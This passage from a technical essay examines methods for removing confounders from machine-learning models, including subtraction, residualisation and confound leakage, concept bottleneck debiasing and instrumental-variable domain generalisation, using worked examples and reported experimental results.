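We accept a higher error on the training distribution because the correlation between age and severity may change. In the table, this correlation is 0.6, as in training, then 0, then −0.6. The effects on the symptom stay at 0.5 and 0.4, and the variances of age and severity stay at 1. Always guessing the mean would give an error of 1.

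| Input to the linear model | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Counterfactual | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Counterfactual in training, raw in testing | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Residualised with the training coefficient | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Residualised, coefficient refitted on test data | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The counterfactual input has the same error at every correlation, because X − 0.4C contains only severity and noise. Its error is lower than the raw input's once the correlation falls below about 0.25. Adjusting only the training data gives slightly larger errors than using raw inputs (third row).

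In the fourth row, where the correlation reverses, residualisation has the lowest error in the table. The residualised input contains −0.3C, and older patients are now less ill, so its bias against them happens to help. An analyst could rely on this only by knowing in advance that the correlation would reverse. The advantage disappears if the analyst refits the coefficient on the test data, which is how Chaibub Neto derives the error of residualisation.

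His simulations show the same contrast across more cases. He drew the effects on the input at random between −3 and 3, trained on 10,000 examples, and tested each model on nine datasets in which the covariance of confounder and label ran from −0.8 to 0.8 and the confounder's variance rose from 1 to 3. Over 1,000 repetitions, the error after subtraction barely changed across the test sets, while the error after residualisation varied widely. When he also let the label's variance rise from 1 to 3, both errors changed, but the error after subtraction was still much more stable.

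In an earlier set of simulations, Chaibub Neto tested how much adjusting new data matters. He used ten features and a training covariance of 0.8, then moved the covariance in steps to −0.8. He compared subtraction with two methods that correct only the training data, one by removing the confounder's effect on the features and the other by breaking its association with the label. Both were less stable than subtraction, which suggests that rebalancing a training set may not be enough if new inputs are left unadjusted.

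All of these simulations hold fixed how the label and confounder produce the input. Chaibub Neto argues that this is realistic in medicine, because clinics often differ in which patients they see but less often in how a disease produces symptoms in a patient of a given age or sex. The argument is plausible for symptoms but less so for images, because a new scanner can change how they all look.

### Coloured digits and the last hidden layer

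A linear regression of raw pixels on "cow" and "grass" would fit badly because an animal can appear anywhere in a picture. Chaibub Neto therefore applies the subtraction to the last hidden layer of a trained network. The output layer of a classifier is essentially a logistic regression on the features in that layer, so training pushes the network towards features that have a roughly linear relationship with the label. The analyst passes every image through the network, adjusts the features one at a time, and fits a new logistic regression to the adjusted features, without retraining the network.

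He tested this on a version of Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits. In the training set, he coloured 98% of the low digits (0 to 4) green and 98% of the high digits (5 to 9) red. In the six test sets, colour matched the label in this way for 98%, 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of images. A small convolutional network produced 16 features in its last hidden layer. He repeated the experiment 100 times with different random colourings.

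Without adjustment, accuracy dropped sharply as the test colours moved away from the training colours. With adjustment, it stayed high on all six test sets. The adjusted classifier was less accurate than the unadjusted one when 98% of the colours matched, and slightly less accurate when 90% did, because colour was still a helpful clue in those sets. Chaibub Neto reports the accuracies only as box plots, so the size of each gain is hard to state precisely. Results were similar for pictures of clothing coloured in the same way, though accuracy was slightly lower and noisier.

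He also compared subtraction with balancing, which tries to break the association between colour and label in the training set. Only 600 images showed a low digit in red, and another 600 showed a high digit in green. He made 24 randomly rotated copies of each and discarded about half the images in the two common combinations, so that each of the four combinations made up a quarter of the data. He then retrained the network. Balancing was better than no adjustment, but worse than subtraction on the test sets with the largest shifts. One likely reason is that rotated copies of 600 digits vary much less than thousands of new digits would. The comparison also favours subtraction somewhat, because the adjusted classifier uses the recorded colour of every test image and the balanced one does not.

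The experiment is an easy case because colour is a single variable with two values, a program can read it off the image without error, and the dataset is large. When colour and label agree 98% of the time, their correlation is 0.96, which makes the standard error of the colour coefficient about 3.6 times what it would be if they were unrelated. This hardly matters with 60,000 images, but it could make the subtraction very unreliable with a hundred patients. If colour and label agreed every time, the regression could not separate their effects.

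The coefficients carry over to test images only if images with a given label and colour look alike in the training and test sets and the network has not memorised its training images. Chaibub Neto argues that they carry over by construction, because the same network processes both sets, but a network that has memorised its training images will produce features that follow the training labels more closely than they follow new ones. Subtraction also cannot recover anything the network failed to learn. If colour predicted the label so reliably that the network ignored shape, removing colour from the features would leave mostly noise.

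Chaibub Neto chose each digit's colour according to its label, so colour was strictly an effect of the label, not a confounder. He notes that the calculation is the same either way, because the method subtracts aC in both cases. But if C were a real sign of the disease, subtracting aC would remove useful evidence, so the analyst has to judge whether C should be removed.

### When one straight line does not fit

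The subtraction removes only what the first-stage regression captures. Chaibub Neto simulated data in which the squares of the label and the confounders affected the inputs, then adjusted the inputs with ordinary linear regression. In many of the simulated datasets, the predictions still depended on the confounder among cases with the same label. Subtraction still had lower squared error than residualisation, but part of its accuracy came from the confounder it was supposed to remove.

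His repair is an additive model, which replaces each straight line with a smooth curve estimated from the data:

X = m + f(Y) + g(C) + W.

The analyst then subtracts g(C) instead of aC. In the simulations, this removed nearly all of the remaining dependence. When the true relationships were linear, it gave almost the same results as linear regression. When they were curved, squared error rose because the classifier could no longer use the confounder to improve its predictions. Anyone who chose between the two models by test error on similar data would therefore choose the one that still used the confounder.

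An additive model still assumes that the confounder has the same effect whatever the label is and wherever the data come from. *Learning beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (2026) addresses differences between data sources, using brain scans from several hospitals. Its features measure how closely the activity of pairs of brain regions is correlated, and the relationship between these features and patient characteristics can vary between hospitals. Suppose that age raises a feature by 0.2 per unit at one hospital and by 0.6 at another, with equally many patients and the same spread of ages at each. A pooled regression gives 0.4. Subtracting 0.4C leaves −0.2C in the first hospital's data and 0.2C in the second's, so the feature still depends on age, in opposite directions at the two hospitals. The paper's remedy is to fit a separate regression for each hospital in the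 training data, using a method that limits the influence of extreme values. A hospital that contributed no training data has no such regression, which is a problem if the model is meant for use at new hospitals.

### Confound leakage

A linear correction that works with a linear second stage can fail with a nonlinear one. When Chaibub Neto gave the adjusted features from the coloured digits to a random forest, which averages many decision trees, its predictions still depended on colour, and its accuracy fell much further under strong shifts than that of logistic regression. Subtraction removes colour's effect on each feature's average, but colour can also affect the spread or shape of a feature's distribution, which a decision tree can detect.

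Residualisation can add information about the confounder to features that had almost none, as Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage*. The simplest case is a feature with values 0 and 1 and a confounder that splits people into two groups. Regressing the feature on the confounder and keeping the residuals subtracts each group's mean from its values. If the means are 0.50 and 0.51, the first group's values become −0.50 and 0.50, and the second group's become −0.51 and 0.49. The original values gave almost no information about which group a person belonged to, but each residual identifies the group exactly. A linear model can make little use of these small differences, but a decision tree needs only a few thresholds to separate the groups.

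Hamdan and colleagues simulated a binary feature of this kind and used the label itself as the confounder, the most extreme case possible. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Swapping two values of the feature raised the AUC after residualisation from 0.52 to 1.00.

They then used the same extreme confounder on ten public datasets. Residualisation should have removed everything useful, and performance did fall with logistic regression. But it improved on eight of the ten datasets with decision trees, on seven each with random forests and small neural networks, and on five with a non-linear support vector machine. To test whether the correction had uncovered a real signal or leaked the confounder, they shuffled the features before residualising them, which destroys any real relationship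 with the label. In a dataset on bank customers, a decision tree scored 0.48 on the shuffled features, as it should, but 0.99 after residualisation.

No real confounder is identical to the label, so these figures exaggerate the danger. With simulated confounders whose correlation with the label ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, Hamdan and colleagues still found signs of leakage in five of the ten datasets. Skewed features cause leakage as well as rounded numbers, and the effect grows with the number of features. In one simulation with a two-valued confounder and 100 skewed features, residualisation raised the share of the label's variance predicted by a random forest from about zero to 18%.

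The most worrying result comes from real data. Hamdan and colleagues tried to identify attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 features of the speech of 126 people. A random forest had an AUC of 0.71. This rose to 0.86 after they residualised the features on age, sex, education and a depression score, and to 0.91 with the depression score alone. But shuffled features, which contain no signs of ADHD, reached 0.84 after the same correction. The classifier was mostly detecting depression, which was strongly correlated with the diagnosis in this sample. Without the shuffled features for comparison, a researcher might easily have concluded that removing depression had exposed the true signs of ADHD.

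These experiments tested residualisation, but subtraction is probably vulnerable too. Hamdan and colleagues also estimated the confounder's effect from healthy people only, then subtracted it for everyone. This holds the label fixed, so in a linear model the estimate converges to the same coefficient as Chaibub Neto's regression on label and confounder together. The AUC on shuffled features still rose from 0.51 to 0.79. The arithmetic also supports this, since subtracting aC from a feature with values 0 and 1 gives each group its own pair of values unless a is a whole number.

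*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) describes what may be a milder case. Its models predicted scores on a cognitive test from many features of people's speech, and they did slightly better after sex, age and education were removed. The paper attributes the improvement to leakage. However, the differences were small, and removing a confounder can also improve predictions without leakage, by reducing noise that had hidden a real signal.

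Hamdan and colleagues advise researchers to treat any improvement after residualisation as suspicious and to repeat the analysis with shuffled features. A good score on shuffled features is strong evidence of leakage, but a poor score does not rule it out, because some leakage depends on how feature and confounder vary together, and shuffling destroys that relationship too. In one of their simulations, the shuffled-feature test found no leakage, although leakage was the only possible explanation for the improvement. Keeping the second stage linear, as Chaibub Neto recommends, is safer.

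### Including the confounder in the model

A third option leaves the features unchanged and includes the confounder C as another predictor in the second stage. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, do this in the last layer of a network. They assume that the expected label is f(X) + h(C), and prove that a model trained without C learns f(X) + E[h(C)|X] instead of f(X). The extra term has the same form as the bias from a hidden confounder, with h(C) in place of the error term.

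They also prove that residualising a trained network's predictions does not generally remove this bias. In the example with age and severity, a model trained on the symptom alone gives it a weight of 0.74. Adding age as a second predictor lowers the weight to about 0.63. Residualising the first model's predictions gives 0.74(X − 0.7C), which is uncorrelated with age but keeps the inflated weight. With one feature, this is only an error of scale. With hundreds of features, the network gives too much weight to those that reveal age, and subtracting age afterwards does not correct those weights.

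Pfeuffer and colleagues also object that age may change the brain in ways that increase the risk of disease, and that residualisation discards these changes because they correlate with age. Chaibub Neto likewise concludes that residualisation removes too much, but he assumes that the disease changes the image, whereas Pfeuffer and colleagues are concerned with effects of age that run through the image to the label. The criticism does not depend on the causal direction between image and label, which counts in its favour.

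They tested their method on predicting heavy drinking from brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They resampled the training data to create a strong association between age and drinking that was absent from the test data. An ordinary network's AUC fell from about 0.70 to about 0.62. Refitting the last layer with age as a predictor recovered most of the loss, provided that the network and its last layer learned from different people. Refitting on the same people did not work well, which supports the worry about networks that memorise their training data. Residualising the last-layer features recovered only a small part of the loss, as did LEACE, a method that erases linear information about a variable from a network's features. Refitting the last layer on balanced age groups came closest to matching their method, but it requires dividing age into bands.

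This counts against residualisation more than against Chaibub Neto's subtraction, which differs from both of these methods. His adjustment needs the confounder for every new case, whereas Pfeuffer and colleagues need it only in training. They predict each new case by averaging the predictions for each age in the training data. In the one-symptom example, this gives errors of 0.47, 0.67 and 0.88 at the three correlations in the table, hardly better than the raw input, because the patient's symptom still contains the effect of age. A network with many features can do better by giving more weight to features that age affects less.

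The two methods also have trouble with different confounders. If the confounder can be fully determined from the image, as with the coloured digits, f(X) can reproduce h(C), and more data will not separate them. Pfeuffer and colleagues found that their estimates of f stopped converging in this case. Subtraction can still work, because it needs the confounder to vary separately from the label, not from the image. Pfeuffer and colleagues also show that residualisation does recover its intended target when the confounder is a visible mark, such as a doctor's pen line beside a mole. That target is the image's effect with everything predictable from the confounder removed.

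Neither approach corrects for an unrecorded confounder, and a poor record gives only a partial correction. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that when the recorded value is noisy, the remaining bias lies between the bias with a perfect record and the bias with no adjustment, and that collecting more data does not remove it.

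## Can the label itself serve as the instrument?

Photographs rarely come with an instrument, and an analyst who has no record of the confounder cannot subtract it. *Debiasing Concept Bottleneck Models with Instrumental Variables* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) proposes using the label, which every training photograph has, as the instrument. The argument requires the hidden confounder to be unrelated to the label, so it does not cover cows on pasture and camels on sand.

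### Concept bottleneck models

The method applies to concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts, such as wing colour or beak shape, from the image and then predict the label from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained them on knee X-rays and on CUB, a standard set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct that concept and see how the predicted severity of arthritis changes.

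Training requires an image X, a label Y and a list of concept annotations K for each example. The simplest procedure, sequential training, fits one model to predict K from X, then a second to predict Y from the first model's output. Joint training fits both models at once, so the label can influence the concept scores. On the bird test photographs, the sequential model misclassified 24.3%, the joint model 19.9% and an ordinary network 17.5%.

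A bottleneck does not rule out shortcuts, because the first model may predict a concept from the background. Bahadori gives an example in Amazon Science's *Improving explainable AI's explanations*. If photos consistently show birds with spatulate (spoon-shaped) bills on the water, a model could learn to associate water with that bill shape and then attribute a spatulate bill to a starling beside a lake.

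### Replacing the annotations

Let D stand for the concepts as they would be without the confounder. Bahadori and Heckerman assume that the label causes the concepts and the concepts cause the image:

D = f₁(Y) + ε₁

K = D + h(U)

X = f₂(U, D) + f₃(Y) + ε₂

Here U might be a reflection that changes both the photograph and what the annotator writes down. The term f₃(Y) allows the image to contain signs of the species that the list of concepts omits. The assumption that matters most is that U and ε₁ are independent of Y. Averaging the annotations for each value of the label then gives

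E[K|Y] = f₁(Y) + E[h(U)] + E[ε₁].

The last two terms are the same for every label, so the average varies with the label exactly as f₁ does, even though nobody recorded U. Bahadori and Heckerman call these averages debiased concepts and train on them instead of the annotations:

1. Train a network to predict K from Y. Its output is D̂ = E[K|Y]. If the label is a category, this is just the average annotation for each class.
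2. Train a network to predict D̂ from X, with an estimate of its own uncertainty.
3. Train a network to predict Y from the debiased concepts, averaging its output over random draws from the distribution that line 2 gives for each image.
4. Optionally, train another network to predict from X whatever error remains. If this improves accuracy a lot, the concepts omit much of what the image reveals about the label.

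A new photograph needs neither a label nor annotations, because lines 2 and 3 start from the image.

The label serves as the instrument, the concepts as the input, and the image as the outcome. Exclusion fails in the method's own graph because f₃(Y) is a direct effect of the label on the image. Bahadori and Heckerman deal with this by ignoring that arrow at first. The violation does less harm than it would in 2SLS, because the method never estimates the effect of the concepts on the image. It uses a first stage to clean the annotations, then predicts in the opposite direction, from image to concepts to label. The 2SLS guarantee for a causal slope therefore does not carry over, and it seems better to judge the method as a way of cleaning annotations.

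The cleaning can reduce the error in predicting Y, as a small example shows. Let Y, U and e be independent with variance 1, and let D = Y and K = Y + U. The image has two features, X₁ = Y + e for the bird and X₂ = U for the background. The best prediction of the annotation K is ½X₁ + X₂, which gives the background twice the weight of the bird. A linear model that predicts Y from this score has a squared error of 0.83. After line 1, the target is Y, its best prediction is ½X₁, and the error falls to 0.5.

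The concept score no longer depends on the background, and the label prediction is better too. But ordinary least squares on the two features, without concepts, also has an error of 0.5. The method removes the added error caused by the annotations but does not improve on a plain classifier. It is not expected to, because a confounder that is unrelated to the label affects only the association between the image and the annotations, and creates no spurious dependence between input and label.

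### What the experiments measured

Bahadori and Heckerman first simulated data from their own graph. They drew the label and the confounder as independent lists of 100 numbers and used random matrices to generate the concepts, annotations and image features. Training on the annotations gave biased concepts however large the sample was, and training on debiased concepts came closer to the truth. This confirms the algebra, but the simulation assumed that the label and the confounder were independent. Its labels were also unusually informative, because each list of 100 numbers almost completely determined the 100 concepts, whereas a species name doesn't tell you many of the details of an individual bird.

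Bahadori and Heckerman then turned to the bird photographs, for which a single annotator had marked 312 concepts per image as present or absent and rated how certain each mark was. They converted these marks to a seven-step scale from 0 to 1, with ½ for a part that was not visible. For 112 of the 312 concepts, a network that received the image predicted the annotations better than the species average did. They interpret this as evidence of noise or confounding, and point out that the concepts with the largest gaps all concern the colour of the back or upper tail, which the surroundings could easily affect.

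A more ordinary explanation for the gap is that photographs contain real information that a species average discards. If males and females of a species differ in colour, for example, a photograph should predict the annotation better than the species does, because it shows the individual bird. The comparison cannot distinguish this from confounding.

Debiasing raised the average rank correlation from 0.406 to 0.508, and from 0.283 to 0.389 for the colour concepts with the largest gaps. However, these correlations compare the network's predictions with the species averages, which the debiased network learned to predict. Some increase was therefore almost inevitable, and it does not show that the predictions describe the photographs any better.

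The accuracy result is more informative. The correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of photographs, up from 39.5%. Amazon Science calls this a 25% improvement, which is correct in relative terms. But the starting point was low. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, which used a different network and cleaned concepts, ranked the correct species first for 76% to 80% of photographs.

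Bahadori and Heckerman also used a remove-and-retrain test. For each image, they ranked the concepts by how far the predicted score exceeded that concept's average over all images. They set the lowest-ranked scores to zero, retrained the model that predicts species from concepts, and repeated this with larger shares removed, up to 95%. Accuracy fell less from its starting point with the debiased concepts.

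Concepts that identify the species will do well on this test whether or not they describe the bird in the photograph. The ranking differs from image to image, so the pattern of zeros can itself reveal the species, even when only about 16 of the 312 scores remain.

Individual cases are better evidence for the method. The annotator of one Ivory Gull could not see the relevant parts, so "green back" received a score of ½. The debiased model predicted 0.08, close to the species average of 0.06. In a photograph of a Pelagic Cormorant, where reflections affected the colours, the annotator was certain that the back was green. The model predicted 0.11, and the species average was 0.12. Both predictions look like sensible corrections if the two birds were typical of their species.

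### If the background goes with the species

Without the independence assumption, and leaving out the constant, the average becomes

E[K|Y] = f₁(Y) + E[h(U)|Y].

The last term now varies with the label, so the confounder stays in the debiased concepts. Suppose the correct average score for "spatulate bill" is 0.6 for a duck species and 0 for a starling, and annotators add 0.4 whenever they see water. If half the photographs of each species show water, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, and the difference of 0.6 is correct. If 95% of the duck photographs and 5% of the starling photographs show water, the averages are 0.98 and 0.02, and 0.36 of the 0.96 difference comes from the water. Adding more photographs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

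Bahadori's example, in which birds with spatulate bills consistently appear on water, is of the second kind. It illustrates the problem well but violates the assumption the solution depends on.

If someone had recorded the background, the analyst could regress the annotations on both species and background and subtract the background's contribution, as Chaibub Neto does for image features. This would recover the correct averages of 0.6 and 0, but the next network could still use the water, because water predicts the species and the species determines the target.

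In the two-feature example, suppose the correlation between U and Y is 0.6 instead of 0. The debiased target becomes 1.6Y, and its best prediction from the image is 0.62X₁ + 0.59X₂, so the "debiased" concept depends on the background almost as much as on the bird. Using the true concept, D = Y, as the target changes the weights to 0.39 and 0.37 but not their ratio. The label prediction is again the same as that of ordinary least squares. Its squared error is 0.39 on the training distribution and 0.66 if the background becomes unrelated to the label, while the error of ½X₁ would then be 0.5.

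### What remains of the explanation

Even with an independent confounder, categorical labels cause a second difficulty. Line 1 then produces a table with one row of average concept scores, t(y), for each class. The best prediction of such a target from an image, in the sense of squared error, is

E[t(Y)|X] = Σ P(y|X) t(y),

where the sum runs over the classes. The ideal concept scores are therefore the class probabilities multiplied by the table of class averages, and the image affects them only through those probabilities. Take the correct averages of 0.6 for the duck and 0 for the starling. If a starling beside a lake looks 70% likely to be a duck, its score for "spatulate bill" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, even if a pointed bill is in plain view and the network has merely given more weight to the water.

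The score is a consequence of the classification, though a user would naturally read it as a reason for the classification. With 312 concepts and 200 species, the final model could usually recover the class probabilities exactly by solving a set of linear equations, so the bottleneck need not restrict it. Real networks only approximate this, but training pushes them towards it. This probably explains much of the improvement in species accuracy when Bahadori and Heckerman replaced the annotations.

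The explanation can be clearly wrong for an atypical individual, such as a crow with white feathers. If the network recognises it as a crow, the ideal scores describe the average crow, which is black. Otherwise, they describe a mixture of the species it resembles. In a species with equal numbers of red males and brown females, every bird the network confidently identifies would get a score of about ½ for red.

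The loss would be worse for the X-rays of Koh and colleagues, which have only four grades of severity. Their ten concepts include narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee. Line 1 would assign the same ten target values to every patient with a given grade, so a patient with narrowing on the inner side would receive the same explanation as one with narrowing on the outer side, which would be of little use to a radiologist. Koh and colleagues in fact kept the separate annotations for each X-ray.

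For the birds, however, Koh and colleagues did something very close to line 1. They rounded the class average to 0 or 1, so if more than half of the crows in the data were annotated as having black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. They then dropped concepts present in fewer than ten species, which left 112. (These are not the 112 concepts that Bahadori and Heckerman found easier to predict from images.) They made no causal claim for the majority rule. They wanted to reduce noise, because each annotation came from one crowdworker without expertise in birds. They acknowledged exceptions where a body part is hidden or where birds of a species differ by sex or age. Noise reduction seems a better justification for debiased concepts than the instrument argument, since averaging over the 30 or so training photographs of a species removes much of an individual annotator's error.

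Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this cleaning in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The class-level concepts agreed with the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, or about 84% when the annotator was certain. A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% against the class-level concepts. Bottleneck models scored about 95%, which they can do only by inferring concepts from the species.

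The effect on species accuracy was also large. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on only the true annotations of each photograph, without the image, the best one reached 37.5% accuracy. A jointly trained bottleneck model reached 58.2% with annotations of individual photographs and 72.6% with class-level concepts. The increase from 58.2% to 72.6% resembles the one that Bahadori and Heckerman report, but it was achieved without an instrument. The audit used majority votes rather than fractional averages, but the formula for the ideal scores applies to both.

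To find out which part of the bird each score depended on, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes every concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. After training on class-level concepts, the strongest patch was near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. After training on annotations of individual photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%. The head is the best guide to the species, so the model also used it to predict the colour of wings and tails. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, showing that stronger correlations between concepts can lead to accurate models that use the wrong part of the image. Class averaging makes these correlations as strong as possible, because the species then determines every concept.

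One experiment supports using class-level concepts. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck model. They explain that several species share each concept, so the model sees the concept against several backgrounds. The ideal predictor could have relied entirely on the background, but the trained model evidently did not. The protection was still only partial, since the model misclassified nearly half the birds.

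### Removing spurious concepts directly

Some newer bottleneck models learn their concepts from the data or take them from a language model. A background such as "beach" or "forest" can then become a concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a case using dash-camera footage where background features dominated the learned concepts and red lights were missed. An obvious remedy is to have a person delete the background concepts.

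Deletion often fails, because the remaining concepts carry some of the same information. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) removed concepts associated with gender from a model that recognises activities in photographs. After retraining, the model was no fairer, apparently because it had learned to infer gender from other concepts. Setting the same concepts to zero without retraining reduced measured gender bias by at most half a percentage point.

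They had more success when they kept only the strongest concept scores for each image and trained the model against an adversary learning to infer gender from its predictions. Together these changes lowered the bias measure from 8.68% for an ordinary network to 6.29%, and accuracy fell from 44.1% to 42.7%.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, combine deletion with a correction to the training data. Their method, CBDebug, starts after a user has marked the spurious concepts:

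1. Label: use the old model to score every training image on the deleted concepts.
2. Reweight: train a classifier to distinguish the real pairs of labels and scores from pairs in which the labels have been shuffled. If η is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, its image gets the weight η/(1 − η).
3. Augment: choose mainly images with low weights, and paste or blend in pictures of the deleted concepts without changing the label. A waterbird on water might acquire some bamboo.
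4. Retrain the model on the result.

Shuffling breaks any association between label and background, so each combination's weight is its frequency after shuffling divided by its frequency in the original data. Suppose that half the birds are waterbirds and that 95% of each type appear on the matching background. Each matching combination makes up 47.5% of the data and would make up 25% after shuffling, so its images get a weight of about 0.53. Each mismatched combination makes up 2.5% of the data and gets a weight of 10, so all four combinations count equally after weighting.

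Enouen and Galhotra asked six people to mark spurious concepts in two kinds of model. PIP-Net uses image patches as concepts, and Post-hoc CBM uses text descriptions that CLIP matches to the image. The table shows percent accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model is least accurate. Waterbirds contains water and land birds on both kinds of background, and MetaShift is another dataset with a known spurious correlation.

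| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted, then retrained | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and harmed Post-hoc CBM, which has far fewer other concepts to use. After users deleted the background concepts, ordinary retraining brought the shortcut back, with "water" and "bamboo" among the most important concepts. CBDebug did best in all four rows of the table, but its largest gain, for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, is also the least certain. The standard deviation there was 16.2 points, and reweighting without augmentation did slightly better, at 55.6%.

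A language model could also choose the concepts to delete. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, this raised Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered its average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

CBDebug treats the scores on the deleted concepts as a recorded confounder and weakens their association with the label. Bahadori and Heckerman have to assume this association is absent. CBDebug can weaken it only for a confounder on the concept list that someone recognises as spurious. Enouen and Galhotra also assume that a concept is spurious for every class or for none, so a user cannot delete "water" for ducks and keep it for another class where it is real evidence.

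## Can images from other domains or hospitals serve as instruments?

Domain generalisation means training a model on several sources of data, called domains, so that it works on a source it has never seen. A domain might be a hospital, a wildlife camera or a style of drawing. Researchers usually test this by training on all but one domain and measuring accuracy on the one left out.

For data from several domains, Yuan and colleagues propose using the images from one domain as the instrument for the images in another. Their method, IV-DG (instrumental variable-driven domain generalisation), needs neither a recorded confounder nor an outside variable such as fuel cost.

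### The graph and the linear case

Let X₁ and Y₁ be the images and labels in domain 1. In the graph of Yuan and colleagues, a shared factor F represents whatever stays the same about an animal wherever someone photographs it, such as its size and limbs. A hidden factor U₁ represents what is particular to the domain, such as light and background. Both affect the image, and the image affects the label. U₁ also affects the label directly, which makes it a confounder. In the linear version,

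X₁ = φ₁F + α₁U₁ + e₁

Y₁ = λX₁ + β₁U₁ + ε₁

Domain 2 has its own images X₂ and its own hidden factor U₂, but the same F and the same λ. If the graph is right, X₂ meets all three instrument conditions. It is correlated with X₁ because F affects both, it is unrelated to U₁, and F affects the label only through X₁. The first stage regresses X₁ on X₂, and the second regresses Y₁ on the fitted values. Yuan and colleagues prove that the resulting slope converges to λ.

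For a numerical case, take F, U₁, U₂ and e to be independent with variance 1, and let

X₁ = F + U₁, X₂ = F + U₂ and Y₁ = X₁ + 2U₁ + e.

This is the earlier example with F in place of Z, except that the analyst sees F only through the other domain's images. Least squares again gives a slope of 2. X₂ has a covariance of 1 with both X₁ and Y₁, so 2SLS gives 1/1 = 1, the true slope.

The proof also requires F to affect every feature and every linear combination of features, which is a form of the rank condition. A feature that depends only on the background violates this condition, because images from another domain cannot predict it. Its slope then cannot be determined from the data, which is a problem because the method is supposed to neutralise background features.

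Another assumption is that F and U₁ are unrelated. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge in passing that this may fail, since lambs tend to be photographed on grassland. The problem is serious, because the spurious dependence between cows and pasture is itself a link between an animal's shape and its background. If F and U₁ have a correlation of 0.6 in the example, the 2SLS slope rises from 1 to 1.75. Least squares still gives 2, so the instrument removes only a quarter of the bias.

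Whether exclusion holds depends on what Y stands for. If Y is the animal, its size and limbs are part of what makes it a cow, whether or not anyone photographs it. F then affects the label other than through the image, which violates exclusion. In the extreme case, Y₁ = F and X₁ = F + U₁. Editing the image would not change the animal, so the causal slope is zero, but 2SLS gives a slope of 1. Predicting Y₁ with that slope gives a squared error of 1, no better than guessing the mean, while least squares gives a slope of ½ and an error of ½.

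If Y is instead an annotation by someone who sees only the photograph, exclusion holds, but there is no hidden confounder to remove, just as under Wang and Jordan's assumptions. The graph fits best when annotators also know where each picture was taken and the location influences their labels. That may happen, but it is a much narrower problem than the one about cows and camels.

### Which image goes with which?

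To regress X₁ on X₂, the analyst needs pairs of images. In the proof, the two images in each pair share the same value of F, as if they showed the same animal in both domains. Real datasets contain different animals in each domain, and pairing their images at random makes X₂ unrelated to X₁. X₂ then fails the relevance condition, and 2SLS divides zero by zero.

Yuan and colleagues therefore pair images by class, matching a cat in one domain with any cat in the other. They argue that all cats share one F. This pairing restores relevance, but it makes the instrument X₂ depend on the label, and therefore on the hidden confounder that affects the label.

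The example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose all variables are normally distributed, domain 2 generates its labels in the same way as domain 1, and we pair each image in domain 1 with one in domain 2 that has the same label. X₂ then equals 4/11 of Y₁ plus noise that is unrelated to anything in domain 1. Its correlation with U₁, which should be zero, is 0.77. The slope becomes

Cov(X₂, Y₁)/Cov(X₂, X₁) = Var(Y₁)/Cov(X₁, Y₁) = 11/4 = 2.75.

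The two-stage estimate is worse than least squares, which gives 2 when the true slope is 1. The factor of 4/11 cancels, so nothing about domain 2 affects the two-stage estimate. An analyst could replace domain 2's images with the labels of domain 1 plus random noise and get the same slope. Gillen (2023) compares least squares and 2SLS algebraically when their assumptions fail, and notes that it may be unclear which is less biased, though in this example least squares is.

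With categories such as "cow" and "camel", the ideal first stage would give

E[X₁|X₂] = Σ P(y|X₂) E[X₁|y],

where the sum runs over the classes. Each fitted input is a mixture of the class averages in domain 1. If 95% of the cows there stand on pasture, the average cow has mostly pasture behind it, and so does the fitted input. This is the same difficulty that Bahadori and Heckerman face when they use the label as an instrument for the concepts.

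Looking at one class at a time does not help, because among cats, for example, the pairing is random, so X₂ does not predict X₁, and the label never varies. The instrument is relevant only because of differences between classes, and across classes it is no longer independent of the confounder. Yuan and colleagues concede that real datasets may not supply matched sets of instrument, input and label, but defend the method by citing the learning ability of deep networks and their own experiments. Photographs of the same animals in two places would better address the pairing problem, but not the exclusion problem.

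### What the algorithm trains

The version for real images has four steps:

1. Train a feature extractor g and a linear classifier c on the pooled images from all the training domains.
2. Choose one domain as domain 1, and make a copy of g, called g_q, for each other domain q.
3. Adjust each g_q until the features of its images match the features of domain-1 images from the same class. The measure of mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical.
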